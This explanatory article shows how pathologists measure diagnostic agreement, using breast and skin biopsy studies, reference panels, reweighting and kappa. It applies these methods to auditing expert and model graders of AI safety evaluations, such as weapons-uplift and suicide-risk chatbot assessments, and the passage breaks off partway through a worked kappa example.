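# How pathologists check one another's readings, and how the same methods can audit expert graders of AI safety evaluations

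## How pathologists read slides and how experts grade AI outputs

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease by examining tissue, cells and body fluids. A surgical pathologist examines tissue that another doctor has taken from a patient. The pathologist's report largely determines whether the patient has an operation, how extensive it is, and whether drugs or radiation follow. Pathologists rely mostly on visual judgement, and they sometimes diagnose different diseases from the same tissue. The profession has spent decades measuring how often they disagree.

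AI developers now rely on similar judgement in safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model gives harmful help or behaves in unsafe ways. Software can score many of these tests, such as multiple-choice questions. When the output is a long research plan or a conversation with a person in distress, developers often ask a specialist to grade it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, ranks human scoring last of three methods, behind full automation and scoring by another model. Where human scoring is unavoidable, it recommends making the rubric, the written criteria and scale that graders apply, as objective as possible. Developers still use experts for some of the questions on which a model's release depends. Anyone who audits those experts needs to know how much the grades would change if someone else had given them.

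### From biopsy to treatment

Suppose a mammogram shows a small cluster of calcium specks in a woman's breast. A radiologist uses a hollow needle to remove several thin cores of tissue. Technicians fix the cores in formalin to stop decay, embed them in paraffin wax and cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They mount the slices on glass and stain them with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink.

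The pathologist who interprets the slide is its reader. The reader looks at the size and shape of the nuclei, how the cells sit inside the milk ducts, and whether any cells have broken through a duct wall, and then chooses a category. Breast biopsies have roughly four categories: benign tissue; atypia, where the cells look abnormal but are not cancerous; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), where cancer cells remain inside the ducts; and invasive cancer. The reader then writes a report and releases it. Pathologists call the release sign-out. A colleague may look at the slide before or shortly after sign-out, or while preparing for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists review a patient's slides, scans and treatment together.

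Treatment depends on the category. A woman with a benign result usually returns to routine screening. Women with atypia often have more tissue removed and receive closer monitoring. Those with DCIS usually have surgery and often radiotherapy, and those with invasive cancer may also receive drugs that act on the whole body.

Cells become abnormal gradually, and at the border between atypical ductal hyperplasia (the form of atypia that most resembles DCIS) and low-grade DCIS, they can look identical. One common convention separates the two by the size of the abnormal patch, with a cutoff at about two millimetres. Patches just under and just over that size are biologically much the same, yet they get different names and may get different treatment. Two readers who both follow the convention will disagree if their measurements of the same patch fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

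Agreement on borderline ductal lesions is accordingly low. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* tabulates three studies. In one, five pathologists never all agreed on a case, and four of the five agreed on only 20% of cases. In another, nine pathologists all agreed on 32%. In the third, six pathologists who had first received standardised criteria and instruction all agreed on 58%, but they read a different set of lesions, so training may not account for the whole difference. All three studies covered borderline lesions, so they are a poor guide to agreement on breast biopsies in general, most of which are easier to read.

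Measured accuracy depends partly on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia* is a Swiss study of two neighbouring growths in the milk-producing lobules, atypical lobular hyperplasia and lobular carcinoma in situ. It cites earlier work in which pathologists correctly classified 17% of the former and 58% of the latter. When the researchers counted both growths as one category, accuracy rose to 74%. It rose because merging the categories removed the distinction the readers found hardest, not because the readers had become more skilled. Merging also removed whatever the treating doctor might have learned from that distinction.

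### From prompt to release decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each release, describing the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the reasons for the deployment decision. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon, a threshold it calls CB-2.

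Part of the evidence came from specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. They had web search and research tools, and they generally worked with an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Each expert developed a scenario with the model by writing prompts and reading the responses. The same expert then graded the scenario on two scales, a role that corresponds to that of a pathologist reading a slide.

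The uplift scale measures how much the model adds to what people could do without it, and runs from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights of the kind only a world-leading expert could offer. The feasibility scale runs from 0, for fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

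The biology experts gave a median uplift score of 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet placed an Anthropic model at the world-leading level. Anthropic weighed these grades with automated tests and other exercises and concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, but still restricted access to the model's dual-use biology capabilities.

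The split among the chemists only partly resembles three pathologists disagreeing over a slide, because each chemist rated a scenario that he or she had developed. The 0 could have come from a severe grader or from an unproductive session with the model. If all three had graded all three scenarios, an auditor could separate these explanations. The card plots each expert's rating as a dot, without a measure of agreement. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticized its heavy reliance on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons.

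In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants spent five hours writing a laboratory plan with help from an assigned model, and one subject-matter expert marked every plan against 14 weighted pass/fail indicators. This held all the plans to the same person's standard, but nobody can tell from the scores whether a second expert would have ranked the models the same way. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped to write it, and the researchers averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of one harsh or lenient grader, but an average alone can be the same whether the graders agreed or were far apart.

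In mental health, researchers have measured how often experts disagree when grading the same AI outputs. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. Three licensed clinicians, who did not know which chatbot had produced each conversation, rated it on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Of the 450 sets of three ratings, 336 (74.7%) were unanimous, 113 were split two to one, and one contained three different ratings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports similar agreement among clinicians, 71 to 77%, on whether a response was desirable.

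The clinicians' disagreements differ from those at the edge of DCIS. The most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst (27.5% of the disagreements between pairs of clinicians), even though the rubric had a middle rating for responses that were suboptimal but unlikely to do harm. A continuum with blurred borders would mostly produce disagreements between adjacent ratings. One plausible cause is the rubric's rule that the most severe fault on a dimension decides the whole rating. If one clinician notices that the chatbot failed to offer a crisis line and another misses the omission, the first can give the worst rating and the second the best.

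The last step is to decide on release using the reported results, and the decision is seldom a plain yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Grades are tied less closely to the release decision than a diagnosis is to its treatment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the newer system card's finding that no report in one graded exercise scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model did not cross the second biology threshold, but complained that it was unclear how high a score would have crossed it.

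### Discordance, error and self-inconsistency

*Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's later review. Other doctors had sent the specimens to a Brazilian university laboratory for consultation or a second opinion. A difference between two readings of the same case is called a discordance, whichever reading is right. Discordances are fairly common in ordinary practice. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, which tests a new imaging method, cites a pre-operative review that found 403 discordant cases among 4,950 breast biopsies (about 8%).

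Those 403 may not all be mistakes by the first pathologist. The College of American Pathologists cautions in *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015) that not all disagreements are errors, and that later evidence has sometimes shown the second opinion to be wrong. To call a reading an error, an auditor needs a standard to compare it with, usually a reference diagnosis that a panel of experts has agreed on.

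Some errors also matter more than others. The College found that most of the literature defined a significant error in one of three ways: by a clinically important change in the diagnosis, by a real or potential change in treatment, or by a real or potential change in the patient's outcome. The definition used affects how many errors count as significant. A reader who calls DCIS atypia has made a significant error by the diagnostic definition, even though the patient may fare no worse if the surgeon removes the whole area anyway. Grading AI outputs raises the same difficulty. An uplift score of 1 where the reference grade is 2 is wrong, but the error may be too small to affect any decision about release.

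Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. The same imaging paper cites research in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies after six months, having already issued reports on them. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. Since pathologists match their own reading of a borderline lesion only about half the time, a disagreement between two of them over such a lesion is weak evidence that either is incompetent.

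The equivalent check on a grader is to bring back an old output, without the old grade, and ask for a new one. Bentley and colleagues did this with autograders, which are language models that score another model's outputs. They ran four autograders five times each over the same conversations and got almost the same ratings every time. The clinicians rated each conversation only once, so the study doesn't measure their repeatability. High repeatability also doesn't show that a grader is accurate, because it can make the same mistake on every run.

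### Sensitivity and specificity

Agreement figures count missed dangers and false alarms together, while sensitivity and specificity measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that the grader passes. For a pathologist deciding whether tissue contains cancer, sensitivity is the share of cancers called cancer, and specificity is the share of cancer-free biopsies called cancer-free.

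Bentley and colleagues found that their autograders had a sensitivity of 77.4% to 84.9% for the worst rating, high potential for harm, with the clinicians' consensus as the reference. The autograders therefore missed about 15% to 23% of the clinicians' worst ratings, even though their overall agreement with the clinicians was strong.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other. A grader who flags every output has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. Most real graders fall between flagging everything and flagging nothing, and a stricter standard generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

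The share of a grader's flags that are correct depends on how rare unsafe outputs are. OpenAI compares the search for rare unsafe conversations to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a grader with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks a million outputs, 100 of which are unsafe. The grader catches 99 of the unsafe outputs and flags 9,999 safe ones, so about one flag in a hundred is correct. On a test set in which half the outputs are unsafe, 99% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

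### Where the comparison holds

| Pathology | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Stained slide | Model output |
| Diagnostic category | Grade on a rubric |
| Reader | Grader |
| Treatment threshold | Release decision |

These correspondences are close enough to make pathology's methods worth trying, but two differences could limit what carries over.

Pathologists share a long specialist training and work from published classifications that hospitals in many countries use. Two pathologists in different cities generally mean the same thing by DCIS, even when they disagree about whether a slide shows it. Graders often have much less in common. The technical experts in the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* could qualify through advanced doctoral study, weapons expertise or, for the radiological and nuclear domains, decades of technical work at a reactor. Bentley and colleagues note that no universal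 guidelines yet establish what a chatbot must do when a user is at risk of suicide. They assembled their rubric from research, clinical guidance and outside consultation. Two graders may therefore differ because they disagree about what a good response is, and that problem is harder than a misread slide.

Some diagnoses can also be checked later against whether the patient stays well or falls ill, but this check is slow and noisy. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* describes studies that followed women after breast-conserving surgery to see whether tumours returned in the same breast more often in those with atypical ductal hyperplasia. In one, with a median follow-up of 6.5 years, tumours returned in 3 of 54 women with the lesion at the edge of the removed tissue and in none of 36 without it. Another found the opposite pattern over 4.8 years, with tumours returning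 in 1 of 99 women with the lesion and 17 of 329 without. Treatment also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because once a surgeon removes a lesion, no one can see what it would have become.

Graders of dangerous plans have even less evidence to check their scores against, because nobody can responsibly test a weapons plan by carrying it out. The evaluation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* included no laboratory work, so it could not establish whether the plans would work. The users in the suicide-risk study were language models, so there were no patients whose later health could settle disagreements between the clinicians.

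## Building the test set and the reference answer

If neither a patient's later health nor a laboratory can show which reading was right, an auditor has to build a standard to score readers against. Joann Elmore, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, led the two largest American studies to do so. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) collected 6,900 readings of 240 breast biopsies from 115 pathologists. *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) collected 8,976 readings of 240 skin biopsies from 187 pathologists, many of whom read the same slides again at least eight months later. Three independent readings of Elmore's own skin biopsy, which ranged from benign to invasive melanoma, prompted the skin study.

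### Choosing the cases

Asking specialists for good slides is the easiest way to build a test set, but they tend to offer textbook examples and memorable puzzles. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) describes how the breast team avoided this by choosing at random from the records of 19,498 biopsies in New Hampshire and Vermont.

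Atypia makes up 4 to 10% of breast biopsies, so a random sample of 240 would have included only about 10 to 24 cases. The team therefore used stratified sampling, which means sorting the cases into groups, or strata, and drawing a chosen number at random from each. Five original diagnoses, two age bands and two levels of breast density gave 20 strata. The team oversampled atypia and DCIS, drawing a larger share than a pathologist would normally see, because these diagnoses are uncommon, difficult and important for treatment. It also oversampled women in their forties and women with dense breasts because it expected more disagreement about their biopsies. The final set held 72 benign cases, 72 of atypia, 73 of DCIS and 23 invasive cancers.

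The team could not get tissue for every case, because some hospitals had discarded it and others never answered the requests. It replaced each missing case with the next one on the random list for the same stratum. It rejected cases only for practical reasons, such as too little tissue on the slide, and never because a case was ambiguous. One laboratory then cut and stained new slides for every case, so that differences in staining would not add to the disagreement.

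Oster and colleagues calculated that 100 pathologists reading 60 cases each would give a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 4.8 percentage points in misclassification between younger and older women with atypia or DCIS. Few pathologists would read 240 slides for a study, so the team divided the slides into four sets of 60. To make the sets equally hard, the team grouped cases of similar type and difficulty in fours and randomly assigned one case from each group to each set. Each pathologist read one set, and between 27 and 30 pathologists read each slide.

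The skin team followed the same plan with melanocytic lesions, growths of the skin's pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. It stratified the biopsies by patient age and original diagnosis. All the biopsies came from a single specialist practice in Washington State, a narrower source than the breast registries.

### Agreeing on a reference diagnosis

Each study then needed a reference answer for every case. In the breast study, three internationally known breast pathologists each read all the slides without seeing the original diagnosis or the others' diagnoses. For each slide they recorded a diagnosis, whether it was borderline, whether they would want a second opinion, and how difficult it was on a scale of 1 to 6. When they disagreed, they met around a microscope with several eyepieces and discussed the slide until all three agreed.

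Before any discussion, the three panel members were unanimous on 180 of the 240 cases (75%). This figure isn't directly comparable to the 75.3% of participants' readings that matched the panel, because unanimity requires three people to agree, while a participant only had to match one fixed answer. Panel members' individual first diagnoses matched the final one 90.3% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia. This is a closer comparison, but it still favours the panel because its members' opinions went into the final answer.

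*Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology* (Allison, Reisch and colleagues, 2014) analysed 16 hours of transcripts from the panel's meetings to find out why its members had differed. Most of the differences that came from the pathologists themselves were about whether a case met the criteria for a diagnosis, most often atypia. Other differences had nothing to do with judgement and came from poor slides or from coding mistakes, in which someone had put a written diagnosis into the wrong category. The coding mistakes led the team to develop a standard electronic form. An auditor who doesn't check why experts differed will count clerical errors as differences of expert opinion.

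A three-person panel may have its own diagnostic habits, so both teams tested how much their results depended on the panel's answers. In 17 cases, the breast team's panel was first split, then settled on a diagnosis other than the one participants chose most often. Replacing those diagnoses with the participants' most common choice, or dropping the 17 cases, changed the results little.

The skin team scored everyone against three references: the consensus of three experienced skin pathologists, the most common answer among the 74 participants with specialist certification or fellowship training in skin pathology, and the most common answer among all 187 participants. The scores shifted, but for the three middle categories more than 40% of readings disagreed with the reference, whichever one the team used. The low scores therefore can't be explained by unusual judgments from the three experts.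 They could still reflect a mistake that most pathologists share, which no vote among them would reveal.

### What single readers did

Elmore and colleagues gave each pathologist in the breast study one slide per case, in random order, with the woman's age and the type of biopsy. They set no time limit and gave no definitions of the categories. They asked the pathologists to read as they would at work, so the results reflect each pathologist's everyday standard. The researchers then grouped the readings by the panel's diagnosis.

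| Panel's diagnosis | Matched | Over-interpreted | Under-interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

When participants missed atypia, they mostly called it benign (719 of 2,070 readings), but 353 readings called it DCIS. The misclassifications were spread widely over pathologists and cases, so removing a few poor readers would not have solved the problem. Pathologists who read 20 or more breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Participants also had some sense of when they might disagree with the panel. They matched it on 81% of the readings they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder.

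In the skin study, the reporting form offered 56 diagnostic terms, and pathologists used an average of ten different ones per case. One slide received 18 names from 36 pathologists. The researchers therefore grouped the terms into five classes according to the treatment each would normally call for. Class I needs no further treatment. In classes II to IV, the surgeon removes progressively wider margins of skin, and class V may also call for a lymph node biopsy or drugs. Grouping removed the differences that were only verbal, but much disagreement remained. Participants agreed with the panel 92% of the time in class I but only 25% of the time in class II, which covers moderately abnormal moles. They placed most of the class II moles in class I.

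### Reading the same slide twice

Two pathologists may disagree because they hold different standards or because each applies a single standard inconsistently. Having each pathologist read the same slides twice separates these two causes. Elmore and colleagues had 118 pathologists read their glass slides a second time, in a new random order, without telling them they had seen the cases before.

The pathologists put 67% of the cases in the same class as they had the first time. Two different pathologists reading the same slide chose the same class 55% of the time, so having one pathologist do all the reading would have raised agreement by only about 12 percentage points. Pathologists were again least consistent in the middle classes. They repeated 83% of their class V diagnoses, 77% of class I, 63% of class IV, 60% of class III and 35% of class II.

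The long interval was meant to let memories fade. Training exercises often use much shorter ones. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored 15 samples for a protein that helps to guide drug treatment, and scored them again the next day. They gave the same answer 95.9% of the time at one cutoff and 91.4% at another. Some of that consistency may have come from memory, but the task was also easier, since each cutoff allowed only two answers. The breast repeat-reading study, *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), used 60 specimens and an interval of at least nine months. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites the result but gives the interval as six months.

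A repeat reading also provides a baseline for testing a change in working conditions. In *Accuracy of Digital Pathologic Analysis vs Traditional Microscopy*, Onega, Barnhill and colleagues (2018) randomised 87 of the skin pathologists to do their second reading either through the microscope again or on a screen. The screen group assigned a different class the second time in about 37% of cases, and the microscope group did so in about 33%, a difference that could easily have been chance. Without the microscope group, it would have been natural to blame the screens for the changes.

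### Reweighting to ordinary practice

Oversampling makes the overall score misleading. Only 52% of readings in the skin test set matched the panel, because three-quarters of the cases came from classes III to V. In practice, most skin biopsies of this kind show harmless moles. The researchers corrected for the oversampling with figures from a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | Share of test set | Share in practice | Readings matching the panel |
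|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Common mole | 10% | 83.1% | 92% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 15% | 8.3% | 25% |
| III | Melanoma in situ | 25% | 4.5% | 40% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 24% | 2.2% | 43% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 25% | 1.9% | 72% |

The correction multiplies each class's concordance by its share in practice and adds up the results:

(0.831 × 0.92) + (0.083 × 0.25) + (0.045 × 0.40) + (0.022 × 0.43) + (0.019 × 0.72) ≈ 0.83

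Using unrounded figures, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses, with 8.0% over-interpreted and 9.2% under-interpreted. Class I accounts for nearly all the improvement.

A patient has a slightly different concern, which is how likely a panel is to agree with the diagnosis on their report. The estimates were 26% for a class II diagnosis, 35% for class III and 51% for class IV. Participants moved only about 5% of class I cases up to class II, but class I is ten times as common, so misread ordinary moles make up more than half of all class II diagnoses. The overall figure can therefore be reassuring even when a panel would disagree with most diagnoses in some categories.

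For American women aged 50 to 59, the same adjustment raises the share of breast readings confirmed from 75.3% to 92.3%. For atypia diagnoses, the adjusted share is about 38%.

Reweighting assumes that pathologists read a class II lesion the same way in a test full of difficult cases as in their normal work, but Oster and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. It also needs a reliable figure for how common each class is. The health plan's figures came from diagnoses made in ordinary practice, which presumably contain some of the same misclassification the study was measuring.

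Records from real consultations are a useful check, though they are also biased. *Interobserver variability in histopathologic diagnosis* reports that a hospital disagreed with 33% of the original diagnoses when it reviewed 1,491 melanocytic lesions from outside institutions. This is about twice the rate the reweighted skin results imply, perhaps because doctors are more likely to send out cases that worry them.

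### The dispute over the breast study

The breast results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2015, and news reports gave many readers the impression that a quarter of breast biopsy diagnoses might be wrong. The College of American Pathologists responded that the study, by design, did not reflect current practice. Halasey, the editor of the laboratory magazine *CLP*, asked three critics about the study, two of whom worked for diagnostics companies. The third, David Dabbs of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, said it was "categorically not a valid study" of agreement in real practice. However, the Harvard pathologist Andrew Beck chose it as an important paper of the year in *Progress in Medicine* (2015).

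The critics objected to the number of hard cases. Titus (2015) quotes Shi Wei, a pathologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, who called the study well designed but said its mix of cases didn't match the real world. The researchers had never claimed that it did. Weaver, a co-author, replied in *Breast pathology study* that the media had misread the paper as a measure of overall accuracy, and that such a measure would require correcting for how common each diagnosis is. The 92.3% figure makes that correction and largely answers the objection, but it doesn't improve the result for atypia, the category the study was mainly about.

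The objection to reading a single slide is harder to dismiss. At work, pathologists can look at several slides, order special stains and ask a colleague, and the study allowed none of this. Elmore and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and said they used one slide so that more pathologists would take part. Their data give some idea of how much consultation might have helped. Participants said they would have wanted a second opinion on 2,451 of the 6,900 readings, and they matched the panel on only 63% of those. But they also differed from the panel on 18% of the readings for which they wanted no second opinion. These made up nearly half of all discordant readings, and consulting only when in doubt would not have changed them.

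Dabbs also argued that a diagnosis is partly a decision about what should happen next. A pathologist who sees a borderline lesion in a needle biopsy may call it atypia, knowing that the surgeon will then remove the whole area and provide more tissue to examine. The researchers had not told participants whether to take treatment into account, and listed this among the study's limitations. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from some pathologists considering treatment while others did not.

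Eric Walk of Roche Diagnostics complained that 95% of the participants had no fellowship training in breast pathology. This was by design, since the study set out to sample practising pathologists. The 27 participants who counted as experts, by training or reputation, agreed with the panel 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, so a more specialised group would probably have done only a little better.

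A British study, *Diagnostic concordance of breast pathologists* (Rakha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2016), found closer agreement than the American one. It reviewed 240 consecutive lesions from a national scheme that sends the same cases to many pathologists. About 600 people read each case, and agreement was almost perfect. The lesions came from participants' routine work, so hard cases were presumably rarer than in the American study. The researchers also counted benign and atypical diagnoses as one category. Doing the same to the American results removes 919 of the 1,706 discordant readings and raises concordance from 75.3% to 88.6%, before any correction for the mix of cases. The British result is therefore good evidence that pathologists can tell cancer from non-cancer, but it has little bearing on whether they can recognise atypia.

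The most serious objection to the reference came from Walk, who noted that nobody knew which of the women later developed cancer, so nobody could say whether the panel or the participants had been right. Elmore and colleagues concede there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. Their alternative references don't solve this problem because they are also pathologists' opinions. Barnhill (2023), who had served on the skin panel, argues that agreement will stay poor until the boundaries between categories are tied to genetic changes and patients' outcomes.

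Some researchers have chosen cases by their outcome instead. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 experts reviewed ten difficult breast biopsies. In every case, a later, larger sample had been benign and the next annual mammogram normal. This lets researchers compare a reader's answer with something other than pathologists' opinion, but the set is very small and selective.

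### A test set of graded outputs

Most of this design also works for auditing expert graders. Suppose a developer employs clinicians to grade a chatbot's conversations with people in distress, and an auditor wants to know how far to trust the grades. The auditor should start with the full log of graded conversations, because a selection made by the developer would have the same fault as a specialist's favourite slides. The auditor can then stratify the conversations by original grade, kind of risk and model, and should oversample grades next to the cutoff that affects release, just as atypia was oversampled. The auditor can exclude corrupted or incomplete files but should keep ambiguous conversations.

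The conversations that the graders passed need more attention than benign biopsies did, because any missed dangers are among them. Suppose the clinicians passed 9,500 conversations and flagged 500, and the auditor draws 120 from each group. A reference panel judges 60 of the sampled flagged conversations unsafe, and two of the passed ones. Within the sample, the graders caught 60 of 62 unsafe conversations, a sensitivity of 97%. Scaled up to the full groups, however, there are about 250 unsafe conversations among the flagged and 158 among the passed, and sensitivity falls to 61%. That estimate is imprecise, because two cases in 120 are compatible with a true rate of unsafe conversations among those passed of about 0.2% to 6%, which puts sensitivity between 30% and more than 90%. An auditor who cares most about missed dangers should therefore draw more of the sample from passed conversations,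 and can use an autograder to pick out a stratum of suspicious ones.

Graders may recognise a model even after its name is deleted, because models mention their makers, favour particular layouts and refuse in recognisable phrases. The auditor can mask names and dates and show every output in the same font and format, much as the breast team had every slide stained in one laboratory. Rewriting the text is riskier, since a small change of wording can alter how dangerous an answer is. The auditor should mix outputs from different models and put them in a new random order for each grader. After the grading is finished, the auditor can ask graders to guess which model wrote each output. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed and the auditor should say so in the report.

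The dispute over the single slide also applies to AI grading. If graders normally see the whole conversation and can search the web, a test that shows them one reply without web access will measure something other than their usual grading. If the full procedure is too slow for every item, the auditor can use it on a random part of the set and compare the results. The instructions should also state whether to grade the output alone or to consider the consequences of the grade. Otherwise, a grader who knows that a high score may delay a release could adjust the score for that reason, as pathologists may do with borderline needle biopsies.

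Text can be copied, so any number of graders can score the same outputs in the same week. Only one pathologist at a time could hold a set of skin slides, and collecting the data took more than three years. AI evaluations can be short of graders, however. Elmore's team recruited 115 pathologists, while some weapons evaluations rely on fewer than ten experts. With so few, it is better to have everyone grade every item than to divide the items among them.

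Repeat grading is harder to apply to AI evaluations. The model under test may be replaced before an eight-month wait is over, and a striking plan or conversation is probably easier to remember than one mole among 48. Graders may also learn more about the subject in the meantime, so a changed grade could reflect better knowledge. A workable compromise is to bring back a random subset after several weeks, unannounced and mixed with new outputs, and to ask graders at the end which ones they recognised. If they agree with themselves much more often on the items they recognised, the interval was too short. The subset can't be very small, because a grader who repeats 75% of 40 grades has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to judge a group of graders together but hardly enough to rank them.

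Three experts who are not being audited can set the reference grade by following the breast panel's procedure, in which they grade alone, record their reasons and the difficulty of each item, then meet to discuss the items they graded differently. The auditor should keep the first, independent grades and publish how often they were unanimous. Rescoring each grader against the most common grade among all the other graders is also worthwhile. If a grader does badly against one reference and well against the other, the problem may lie with the panel.

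If nobody observes whether a response caused harm, a panel cannot supply that evidence, but parts of a grade can still be checked against facts. Someone can call the crisis line that a chatbot recommended, or verify a calculation in a laboratory plan. Experts can also write items with known flaws, such as a plan for a harmless experiment with one fatal error, and see which graders find the error. These checks test whether graders notice errors in the items they grade. They don't show whether a plan that scores 3 for uplift is more dangerous than one that scores 2. On that question, the auditor can report graders' agreement with the panel but should not call it accuracy.

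The whole procedure needs to be written down. Oster and colleagues followed a published 15-point checklist for agreement studies, which covers how many raters and items there were, how the researchers chose them, and whether the raters worked independently. They proposed adding where the cases came from and how the reference answer was reached. A developer could report all of this in one page of a system card.

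## Calculating agreement between graders

Once several graders have scored the same outputs, an auditor can compare their grades with each other and with the reference grades. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two graders put in the same category.

Raw agreement can be high even when neither grader is paying attention. Suppose two graders each flag a random 5% of outputs as unsafe without reading any of them. They will both pass about 90.25% of the outputs and both flag 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

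kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the agreement expected by chance, the auditor multiplies the share of items that one grader put in each category by the share that the other put there, then adds the products. Kappa is the graders' agreement above that level, divided by the most they could have achieved above it. It is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often.

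### Kappa for the breast readings

The breast study by Elmore and colleagues includes a table that can serve as an example. It compares the participants' 6,900 readings with the panel's reference diagnoses.

| Panel's diagnosis | Read as benign | Read as atypia | Read as DCIS | Read as invasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,803 | 200 | 46 | 21 | 2,070 |
| Atypia | 719 | 990 | 353 | 8 | 2,070 |
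| DCIS | 133 | 146 | 1,764 | 54 | 2,097 |
| Invasive | 3 | 0 | 23 | 637 | 663 |
| Total | 2,658 | 1,336 | 2,186 | 720 | 6,900 |

The matching readings lie on the diagonal and add up to 5,194, so observed agreement is 0.753. The panel called 30.0% of the cases benign and the participants called 38.5% benign, so chance alone would produce agreement on a benign diagnosis in 0.300 × 0.385 of the readings. Adding the other three categories gives the expected agreement:

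(0.300 × 0.385) + (0.300 × 0.194) + (0.304 × 0.317) + (0.096 × 0.104) ≈ 0.280

kappa = (0.753 − 0.280) / (1 − 0.280) ≈ 0.66

This is agreement between the participants and a panel. Two participants reading the same slide could have a different kappa.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, so calling atypia DCIS counts the same as calling a benign biopsy invasive cancer. Weighted kappa answers the same question as kappa but counts distant disagreements more heavily:

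weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

With linear weights, a disagreement counts as the number of categories by which the two readings differ, and with quadratic weights, it counts as the square of that number. Of the 1,706 discordant breast readings, 1,495 were one category away from the panel's diagnosis, 187 were two away and 24 were three away. The linear total is 1,495 + (2 × 187) + (3 × 24) = 1,941, compared with about 7,719 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.75. Quadratic weights give 0.83.

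Auditors should choose the weights before seeing the results, because trying several weightings and reporting the highest agreement can make the same readings look considerably better. The weights should also reflect what the grades are for. On Anthropic's uplift scale, confusing a 2 with a 3 may matter more to a release decision than confusing a 0 with a 1, but standard weights treat the two mistakes alike.

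### How the share of unsafe outputs changes agreement

Kappa also depends on which outputs the graders receive. Suppose two graders each check 1,000 outputs. Both have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Their errors are independent, so one grader's mistake on an output doesn't make the other's more likely.

If 5% of the 1,000 outputs are unsafe, there are 50 unsafe outputs and 950 safe ones. Both graders flag 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the unsafe outputs, or 32, and both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%, or 2. Both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the safe outputs, about 857.4, and both wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, about 2.4. In total, they agree on about 894 outputs, or 89.4%.

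Each grader flags 40 unsafe outputs and 47.5 safe ones on average, which is 8.75% of the total. The expected agreement is therefore (0.0875 × 0.0875) + (0.9125 × 0.9125) = 0.84031, and kappa is:

(0.89375 − 0.84031) / (1 − 0.84031) ≈ 0.33

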